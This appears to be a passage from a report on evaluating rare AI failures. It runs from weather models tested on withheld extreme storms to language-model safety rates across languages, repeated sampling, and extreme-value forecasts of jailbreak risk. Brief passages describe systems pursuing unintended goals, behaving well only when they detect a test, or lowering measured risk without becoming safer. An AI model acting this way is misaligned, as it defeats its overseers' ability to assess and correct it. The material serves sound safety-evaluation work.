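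Many researchers worry more about systems that competently pursue the wrong goal. Christiano calls a failure *benign* if a system performs badly because it doesn't know how to handle a new situation, and *malign* if it stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. Malign failures systematically favour the system's goal at people's expense, while benign ones don't consistently push events in one direction. He considers malign failures the greater threat to humanity's survival. After the story project, Redwood Research also planned to concentrate on catastrophes that only a competent system could cause.

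This argument is persuasive for the largest disasters, because scattered blunders are unlikely to add up to a sustained effort to take control. But Christiano accepts that benign failures can also be disastrous when the stakes are high, just as human incompetence can. Some failures don't fit fully into either category. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they were doing, yet they skilfully pursued that task to the detriment of other people.

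Looking for rare cases can also reveal that a system has learned the wrong goal. The CoinRun program seemed to be pursuing the coin until an unfamiliar level, with the coin moved, showed that it had learned to run to the right. But the search can miss a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Plaut concedes that such a system would probably avoid asking for help too.

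## Testing on withheld extremes: the evidence from weather forecasting

A developer can test whether a model handles a kind of case it has never seen by removing every example of that kind from the training data, retraining the model and testing it on such cases. Weather forecasting suits this test unusually well because instruments record what happened, and developers can compare the model's forecasts with those of programs that calculate the weather from the equations of physics. A weather model also can't detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

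### How a learned weather model works

A learned weather model takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, the model uses each prediction as the next starting point. Developers train these models on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics model (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*). Most use ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

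Many of these models minimise squared error, which favours mild forecasts even when data is plentiful. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best single forecast under squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm will drop 50 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. Forecasting 50 mm for the first town and none for the second is either exactly right or wrong by 50 mm in both towns, so the expected squared error, summed over both towns, is 2,500. Forecasting no rain at all also gives 2,500. Forecasting 25 mm for each town gives only 1,250, even though neither town will get 25 mm.

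This blurring adds to the problem that rare cases count for little in the average. Probabilistic models reduce the blurring by producing many separate forecasts, called an ensemble, and by training on a score that rewards the right spread of outcomes. Each forecast can then show a full-strength storm over one town or the other.

### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran the test on tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. Forecasters grade these storms from Category 1 to Category 5. The researchers measured strength by air pressure at sea level in hectopascals (hPa), which is lower in stronger storms. They prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

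| Training data | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | All moments with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics (roughly Categories 3–5), a quarter of the data |
| Control | The same amount of data, chosen at random from moments without strong cyclones |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Moments with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |
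| No strong Pacific cyclones | Moments with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |

The researchers trained five copies of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, on each version of the training data. They tested them on 20 storms from 2018–2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

Models trained on the full data forecast the storms' growth fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. Models trained without strong cyclones hardly ever forecast pressures below 980 hPa. If the forecast began when a storm was already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 mph in a day in 2023, but these models forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the forecast indicated that it was wrong.

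The control did about as well as the full version, so the failure came from removing the strong storms from training, not from having less data. Standard scores would not have revealed the failure, because models trained with and without strong cyclones were about equally accurate on global weather, on Category 1–2 cyclones and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms.

Withholding strong cyclones from only one ocean basin harmed the forecasts much less. The models forecast that every tested storm in that basin would intensify, many to pressures well below 970 hPa. FourCastNet trained without strong Pacific storms still matched the full version on 3 of the 13 Pacific storms. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the smaller number of examples, since the Western Pacific supplied about half of the strong cyclones.

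Storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressures, and these remained in every version of the data, but they did not help FourCastNet forecast the withheld tropical cyclones. Such storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another, but only for storms that work in the same way.

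The experiment covers one early model and one type of event. It also compares training on all the strong storms with training on none. Restoring them a few at a time would show how many examples the model needs, which is often what a developer most wants to know.

### A new intensity or a new place

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. Over 12 hours, an average of 60 mm of rain fell on a square 100 km across, centred on the city. The highest such average there in the training data of three leading learned models was 33 mm. Yet two of them, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead.

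*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reconciles this with the cyclone results by distinguishing two abilities. *Extrapolation* is forecasting an event of unprecedented strength from weaker local ones. *Translocation* is applying what a model has learned from equally strong events of the same type in other places. The Dubai storm was unprecedented for Dubai, but similar storms elsewhere in the northern hemisphere had brought as much rain or more.

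To test which ability GraphCast had used, the researchers trained it further on altered data. They capped the rain from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm per 12 hours and left Dubai's own records alone. GraphCast's forecast for the 2024 storm then fell to just over 30 mm. It still predicted the storm's winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed. Its original rain forecast had evidently relied on the similar storms elsewhere.

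This is weaker evidence against extrapolation than the cyclone experiment. Capping the rain removes the extreme examples, but it also teaches the model that storms of this type stop at 30 mm, so a model that could have extrapolated might learn not to. Retraining from scratch without the heavy storms would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues thought it would take too much computing for GraphCast.

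Their study also shows that forecasts can be too mild for reasons other than rarity. The third model, FuXi, forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The storm was equally rare in the training data at both lead times, so the researchers attribute most of the shortfall to blurring. For the five heaviest storms of this type in 2020–2023, GraphCast forecast peaks of 30–60 mm when at least 90 mm fell, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm.

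### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Case studies can mislead if the chosen event is unusually easy or hard to forecast. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, therefore collected every record on land outside Antarctica at the times of day they tested. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. These records came from far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring places.

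GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi were compared with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. Across all the forecasts for 2020, the learned models usually had smaller errors than HRES, although Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts and shrank beyond five days.

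In forecasts two days ahead, the learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. They forecast record heat as too cool and record cold as too warm. A model that could never forecast beyond the old record would behave similarly, since its error would be at least 5 °C whenever the weather beat the record by 5 °C. The learned models are not limited that strictly. HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew, and on heat and wind records it had only a mild tendency to forecast too low.

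Many of these records were new only for that place and month. A record for April might be an ordinary temperature in July, and much hotter days occur elsewhere. The models often failed to transfer what they had learned from those days, although the Dubai result might lead us to expect that they would. One impressive transfer therefore doesn't show that a model will transfer reliably.

Testing only on records creates a problem known as the *forecaster's dilemma*. A model that forecast record heat every day would look excellent if testers checked only the days when records fell. Zhang and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where HRES and a version of GraphCast had both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors. The learned models also tended to miss the same records as one another.

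### Evidence that learned models can forecast extremes

Those comparisons used models that issue a single forecast. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three newer, probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones and compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Two of the versions they tested, FGN and an operational version of GenCast, had received extra training on the data ECMWF uses to start its own forecasts. The table shows how often each model assigned a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble to the places where the storm actually went:

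| Model | Years | Storms compared | Better than the physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 2021–2023 | 106 | 58% |
| GenCast | 2021–2023 | 106 | 68% |
| GenCast (operational) | 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| FGN | 2025 | 41 | about 90% |

The two operational models also outperformed the ensemble by a wider margin around cyclones than across the globe. We would expect the opposite if their good average scores came from ordinary weather. The models located the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately than the ensemble. But their peak winds were too weak at short and medium range, while the ensemble's were within 10% of the reference. The comparison leaves out 31 storms that appeared in too few of the forecasts, and it doesn't count false alarms because every test began with a cyclone that really formed.

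Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones greatly reduces the problem of weak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained on 20 terabytes of global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which takes up only about 10 megabytes. Five days ahead, the model's average error in a storm's position was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Three days ahead, its error in wind speed was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, a specialised American physics-based model.

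WeatherNext Cyclones also did better on storms that strengthen very quickly, which are among the most dangerous. One score divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. WeatherNext Cyclones reached 0.5 on this score, compared with just under 0.3 for the best earlier models.

The model is fast enough to produce 1,000 forecasts of the same storm instead of the usual 50. If it assigns an outcome a probability of 1 in 500, a set of 50 independent forecasts has about a 10% chance of including that outcome, while a set of 1,000 has about an 86% chance. Running more forecasts can't reveal an outcome to which the model wrongly assigns zero probability.

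These results refute the broad claim that learned models are bad at extremes. They are consistent with the withheld-storm experiment, because WeatherNext Cyclones had strong cyclones in its training data. Physics-based models remain useful. A combination of existing forecasts predicted wind speed better than WeatherNext Cyclones at long range, and adding the new model improved the combination's forecasts by an average of 6%.

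### Why the studies disagree

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies. Learned models mostly did better on temperature extremes and cyclone tracks, while physics-based models tended to do better on the intensity of events. Results for heavy rain were mixed. There was less evidence on record-breaking events, but it favoured physics-based models.

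Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish events that are rare in the training data from events that go beyond it. A typical Category 2 hurricane is rare, but the training data contains many of them. A temperature 5 °C above the local record is outside the range the models were trained on for that place. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic models to struggle with records too, because they learn from the same history, but they did not test any such models.

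Differences between models matter too, partly because of the data they learn from. ERA5 is too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds, so a model could reproduce it perfectly and still forecast storms that are too weak. That error comes from the training data, not from neglect of a rare case. Beucler and colleagues show that for Typhoon Saola in 2023, a small additional model could use the coarse forecasts to recover much of the missing skill in predicting wind speed.

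The choice of score can reverse a ranking. A model may be the best at predicting a cyclone's path and among the worst at predicting its strength. Messori and colleagues note that conclusions about cyclone intensity can also reverse when researchers check forecasts against observed storms instead of ERA5. They also describe two studies of the February 2021 freeze in North America. In one, a learned model fell behind an American physics-based model by day seven. In the other, two different learned models beat HRES at several forecast ranges.

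Which forecasting model is more useful can depend on what a mistake costs the user. In another study in the review, HRES was better at catching extremes, while the learned AIFS raised fewer false alarms. HRES was therefore more valuable where protection was cheap compared with the possible loss, and AIFS where it was expensive.

### Making extremes to train on

When the historical record contains too few extreme events, developers may be able to simulate more. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, ran 400 simulations of a physics-based climate model in parallel. At intervals, a fast learned model forecast which simulations were heading for a heatwave. The researchers copied those and dropped some that were less likely to produce one, keeping track of the changes so they could still calculate how rare each heatwave was.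 For the rarest events, this took roughly a hundredth of the computing that ordinary simulation would need.

On its own, the learned model misestimated how often heatwaves occur, even those that return about once a decade. It was accurate enough to guide the search but not to replace the physics-based model. Lancelin and colleagues propose using the simulated heatwaves as training data.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from a real storm and search for small changes to the earlier weather that would have made it much worse. Hurricane Fiona moved north to Canada in 2022. In their altered version, it turned west towards the US coast and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, well below the 940 hPa of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size came close to this result. The simulation was too coarse to show the hurricane's core, and the method does not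 give the probability of such a storm. A developer who added too many of these storms to the training data could produce a model that forecasts disasters too often.

Learned models can sometimes produce extremes by themselves. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes StormGen, a model built from Texas rainfall that continues a storm from its first hours. The researchers withheld the 96 most extreme stretches of storm, including Hurricane Harvey, and had StormGen generate 32 versions of each. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. This shows that a learned model can go beyond its training data. However, the researchers had told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict one without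 being told that it is coming.

The withheld-storm experiment offers a way to check whether training on artificial extremes helps. Sun and colleagues suggest adding artificial strong cyclones to the training data from which they had removed the real ones. If the retrained model could forecast real Category 5 storms, developers would have good reason to try the same method with events that have never happened.

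### From weather models to general systems

The same kind of test can be used on other systems. Suppose a model sorts messages to a clinic by urgency. Its developer could retrain it without any examples of the most severe drug reactions, keeping the mild ones, and train a control model with the same number of ordinary messages removed instead. If the new model rates severe reactions as mild, it can't extrapolate from mild reactions to severe ones. The developer could then remove severe reactions only from the Spanish messages, to see whether the model transfers what it has learned from other languages.

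It would be harder to remove every trace of a case from a general model's training data. A program can find every moment in weather data when pressure fell below 988 hPa, but severe drug reactions also appear in textbooks, news reports and novels, often without an obvious keyword. Most fields also lack a single measure of severity, so people would have to decide which cases count as more extreme than the rest.

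Computing time is another obstacle. Each copy of FourCastNet took about a week to train on four processors, so the 25 copies used about 700 processor-days. Developers can't retrain the largest general models 25 times. They could run the test on smaller models, or train an existing model further on altered data, as in the Dubai study. Further training can show what a model relies on, but the model has already seen the extremes.

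The weather models' failures also do not imply that a general system would fail in the same way. FourCastNet learned only from past states of the atmosphere, whereas a general system can read an explanation of how cyclones gain strength and reason from it, or run a physics-based simulation. AI systems in mathematics have already worked out exceptions that nobody had shown them. The test could measure whether a system would do this unprompted for a case it had not recognised as unusual.

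Most fields also lack an equivalent of HRES. When a physics-based model forecasts a record and a learned model misses it, we know that the record was predictable. Without such a comparison, it is much harder to tell whether a rare case that a model missed was predictable.

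## Measuring small groups and estimating failures too rare to see

The weather researchers retrained their model after removing one kind of case from the training data, but few developers can afford to do that with a general system. Usually they have a finished model and a limited number of tests. They can first measure how often the model fails in each group of cases that matters, and then estimate how often it will fail in ways that no test has shown.

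### Why random tests miss small groups

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 randomly chosen cases, and an important group makes up 0.1% of them. The test set will contain about 10 examples from that group. Even if the model fails on all 10, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

Reporting the group's results separately solves that problem, but 10 examples are too few to show that the model is reliable. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

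p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10 tests, this is about 26%. The table shows how the limit falls as the number of examples grows, and how many random tests it takes to find that many examples of a group with a 0.1% share:

| Examples from the group, with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Random tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 100,000 |
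| 300 | 1.0% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 million |

Deliberately collecting 300 examples from the group usually takes much less work than running 300,000 random tests. The developer can still work out the overall failure rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of real use.

Small groups can also look worse than they are. Suppose a model fails on 5% of cases in each of 100 groups, and the developer tests 20 cases from each. There is about an 80% chance that at least one group will show four or more failures, an apparent rate of 20% or higher. Before trying to fix the worst-looking group, the developer should test it again on new examples.

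### Groups that nobody has labelled

A developer can report results by group only if someone has labelled the groups. *Hidden stratification* occurs when a category contains an unlabelled group on which the model does much worse. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one.

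The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It had evidently learned a spurious correlation, relying partly on the drain to detect a collapsed lung. It therefore did worst on patients without a drain, who most need a diagnosis because they have not yet been treated and are in the most danger.

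Researchers can find such groups by asking experts to list them in advance and label them in the test set. To test a model that detects hip fractures, a radiologist labelled 643 fractures by location and appearance. The model found 98.1% of all the fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 fractures were subtle, so one miss changes the second figure by 2.6 percentage points. The method also can't reveal groups that the experts didn't think of.

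Experts can instead look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how a radiologist noticed the problem with drains. This takes less labelling, but a very rare group may contribute only one or two errors, too few to form a pattern.

A program can also cluster cases that the model represents similarly, then compare the clusters' error rates. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for collapsed lungs, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, however, the clusters barely separated the groups the researchers already knew about. The researchers considered only clusters of more than 100 cases, so a smaller group could not have formed its own cluster.

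The bone and joint X-rays also show that rarity is a poor guide to where a model fails. Images with metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, but the model detected them better than average (an AUC of 0.98, against 0.91 overall). It did worst on degenerative joint disease (0.76), which made up 43% of the abnormal cases. The signs of that disease are subtle, and the original labels had missed 40% of the cases.

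Newer methods often use a separate language model to describe each failing group in words. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, warn that such a description may not match the real reason for the failure. Their method works on models that first identify concepts people understand, such as dark skin in a photograph of a mole, and base their answers on those. It can therefore test which concepts change the answer. It also ranks the failing groups to show which to examine first, but it penalises very small ones. A developer looking for rare and dangerous failures may want to remove that penalty.

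People can also guide the search one example at a time. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly chose Montreal. They wondered whether it tends to place cold cities too far north. GPT-5 also got a useful follow-up question wrong, answering that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south.

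In the paper's main experiment, a program chose which online comments a person should label. With labels for 2–10% of the comments, it learned to recognise several groups about as accurately as with labels for all of them. People had already defined these groups, though, and those with distinctive vocabulary, such as comments about Christians, were the easiest to learn.

Medicine has begun to make reporting results for subsets routine. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes testing on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. A recent chest X-ray study, *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, reports separate results for images with and without medical devices. Used alone, one version of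 its software found 100% of lung opacities when a device was present and 97% when none was, while the other version found 94% and 93%.

### Do rarer languages get less protection?

Languages make a good test of whether models do worst where they have the least training data, because a query's language is easy to identify. A *low-resource* language has relatively little text available for training, as with Swahili or Javanese. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

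Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They sent 315 requests, most of them harmful, to 61 model configurations ten times in each of 10 languages, and collected 1.9 million responses. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier result suggested. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worse in English than in the low-resource languages. Across all Grok configurations, the failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

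A model might seem safe in Bengali only because it doesn't understand the request. The researchers checked the Grok models for this and found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of responses. Correcting for it changed the failure rates by less than 1%, and English remained 6–9 percentage points worse than every low-resource language.

The 22 configurations are not independent evidence, because the 61 configurations came from only 16 underlying models, run with different amounts of randomness, and 20 of the 22 belonged to the Grok and DeepSeek families. On a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, but eight of the Grok configurations no longer did and eight GPT configurations now did. So a developer can't assume that a model's weakest language on one test will be its weakest on another. Zhang and colleagues don't know why some models do worse in English.

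To separate the possible causes of failure, they modelled the chance of a safe response as

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is again an S-shaped curve. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The difficulty of the request in English is β, the overall effect of the language is γ, and τ is any extra difficulty that this particular request has in this language. Finally, α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

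The values of τ show that rarity still matters in some cases. After allowing for the overall effect of the language, 44% of requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. A model can therefore have a low average failure rate in a language and still handle particular requests badly.

The test data for a small group may also be poor. Native speakers checked the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations of the requests and found notable problems or worse in 11% of them. Some apparent differences between languages therefore came from differences in the translated requests.

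Other studies also find that whether failures are more common in English or in other languages depends on the model. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 requests in English, but gave 35 unsafe responses to 375 requests in five other languages (9.3%). With only 75 tests, the English rate could still be as high as 3.9%. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the larger Llama 3.3 70B instead failed most often in English. That study also tested harmless requests, because a model can get a low failure rate by refusing nearly everything. GPT-OSS-20B refused 32–45% of the harmless requests.

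*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared 14 models' safety scores in English with their scores on a mixed set of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores on both, while DeepSeek V3.2 did slightly better on the mixed set. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 on the mixed set. English made up a quarter of that set, so Gemini's average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49. That is about 0.16 below its English score, but the mixed score shows a gap of only 0.12.

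To be safe, a model must understand harmless requests as well as refuse harmful ones. Digital Trends reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests in Tigrinya would not reveal that kind of error, so each group needs tests for the specific failures that could hurt its members.

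### The rule of three

Testing by group can only measure failures that happen often enough to appear in a test. If a model has no failures in n tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this limit is very close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If a model has no failures in 3,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

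By the same rule, showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure. A rate that low still matters for a system that receives billions of queries a day. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate. For a one-in-a-billion rate, that chance is about 63% in a billion uses and 95% in three billion.

The rule also assumes that the testers notice every failure. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) found that an automated grader caught 76% of the failures that a person caught. If a grader misses about a quarter of failures at random, n tests with no recorded failures rule out only failure rates above about 3.9/n.

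### Asking the same question many times

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can answer a query safely once and unsafely the next time. Broadwater and Broadwater put 5,694 test queries to two small models, first 5 times each and then 150 times each. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B:

| | 5 answers per query | 150 answers per query |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of all answers | 7.50% | 7.54% |
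| Queries with at least one unsafe answer | 771 | 1,554 |

The short test measured the overall failure rate accurately but missed half of the queries that could cause a failure. Of the 4,923 queries with no failures in the short test, 790 produced one in the longer test. This is expected because five safe answers in a row rule out only failure rates above 45%.

Developers can't ask every query 150 times, but they can guess which ones to repeat. Using only results from the short test, the researchers trained a program to predict which queries would fail later. The 10% of queries it ranked as riskiest contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of those of the other model, Gemma 3n E4B. Choosing the queries most similar to ones that had already failed worked almost as well. However, this kind of search is least likely to find a failure that resembles none of the known ones.

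Some failures take thousands of attempts to appear. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when asked once, but to 74% when asked 10,000 times. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%.

To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They altered the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change. The estimated probability of a harmful answer to a query is

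(1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where x₁ to xₖ are the k sampled answers and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The original model's probability of producing an answer is p, and the altered model's is q.

For example, suppose a particular harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the altered one. In 500 samples, the original model would probably never produce it, while the altered model would produce it about 50 times. Each occurrence counts as only a thousandth of a failure, because the answer is a thousand times more likely in the altered model. The estimate is therefore 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the probability in the original model.

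In tests, this method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internal settings, which outside testers often lack, and it depends on an automated judge of harm. The altered model must also be able to produce every kind of harmful answer that the original can. If it almost never produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low. The researchers tested only single replies from fairly small models that do not reason before answering, so they have not shown how well the method works for long tasks.

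They also found that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model rephrase each of 309 requests 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Even an excellent estimate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably predict how the model will respond when thousands of people phrase the same request differently.

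### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to use these small probabilities. If a model refuses all of 1,000 test queries, counting failures gives an estimated failure rate of zero. But some queries came closer to causing a failure than others, and the pattern among the riskiest may show how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be.

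Their method relies on *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in large samples. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called *Gumbel*. They convert each query's probability p of causing a failure into a score

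ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p does. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the Gumbel pattern implies that for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a and b are constants. The researchers fit this straight line to the ten riskiest test queries and extend it. Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the expected top score by the same amount.

Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, and the tenth riskiest has a chance of 1 in a million. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a third when the queries become ten times rarer, and the straight line continues that pattern:

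| Rarity of the query | Chance that it causes a failure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

No test query comes close to causing a failure reliably, but a million queries would probably include one that causes a failure about once in every 15 attempts.

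Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the probability of failure on the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more.

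The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. It also forecast fairly well which system instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

The researchers made forecasts for sets of queries up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. A popular chatbot may receive a million times as many queries as its developer tested, and nobody has checked the forecasts at that scale. Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because a developer can calculate that without generating any answers. In a smaller, more realistic experiment with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. Importance sampling could greatly reduce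 the computation needed for the realistic version.

### When the forecast fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can be much too optimistic. They used real user queries labelled as toxic in the dataset, and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

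They split the forecast's error into parts:

forecast − true value = T + C − G + a remainder that is usually small

T is noise from having only a few high scores, and it tends to make the forecast too high. C depends on whether the true pattern curves away from a straight line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. G appears when real use contains a rare, risky kind of query that the test set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

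G is the most worrying part for rare cases. If one query in 100 million is of a dangerous kind, a test set of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will include about 100. The ten riskiest test queries then show only how the model handles ordinary queries. No forecasting formula can fix this if the model's behaviour on ordinary queries is a poor guide to its behaviour on the dangerous kind.

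Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the formula. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small test set and a large set that stood in for real use. They forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, and trained the model to reduce

Σⱼ wⱼ (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²

where j runs over the highest-scoring queries in the large set and wⱼ is the weight of each.

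A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When the researchers trained a model without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore lets a query affect training only when the change would lower the risk of failure on that query.

They tested it on a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Especially effective attempts to extract the password made up 0.32% of the queries, so about 87% of test sets of 44 queries contained none. Training for predictability reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. In a second task, a program had to cross a grid that occasionally contained many traps. Training for predictability reduced the error on this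 task by a factor of 14, no better than ordinary training to do the task well. On the toxic queries, a gentler version of the method reduced the error by a factor of about 3.

A model could learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply, where the score would not detect it. The researchers checked this with 8,064 longer replies from each of their medium-sized models. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

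The method needs examples of the dangerous kind of query during training, so it can't prepare a model for a kind nobody anticipated. It is most useful to a developer who knows about a rare danger and expects to make many forecasts from test sets too small to include it.

### Estimating risk from inside the model

The methods so far all depend on running the model on particular queries. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate the risk of a catastrophe without finding any query that causes one. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* outlines how the calculation might work:

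1. Describe the range of possible queries with a probability distribution.
2. Work out approximately how the network's first layer transforms that distribution.
3. Repeat this for each later layer.
4. Read off the probability of a catastrophic output at the end.

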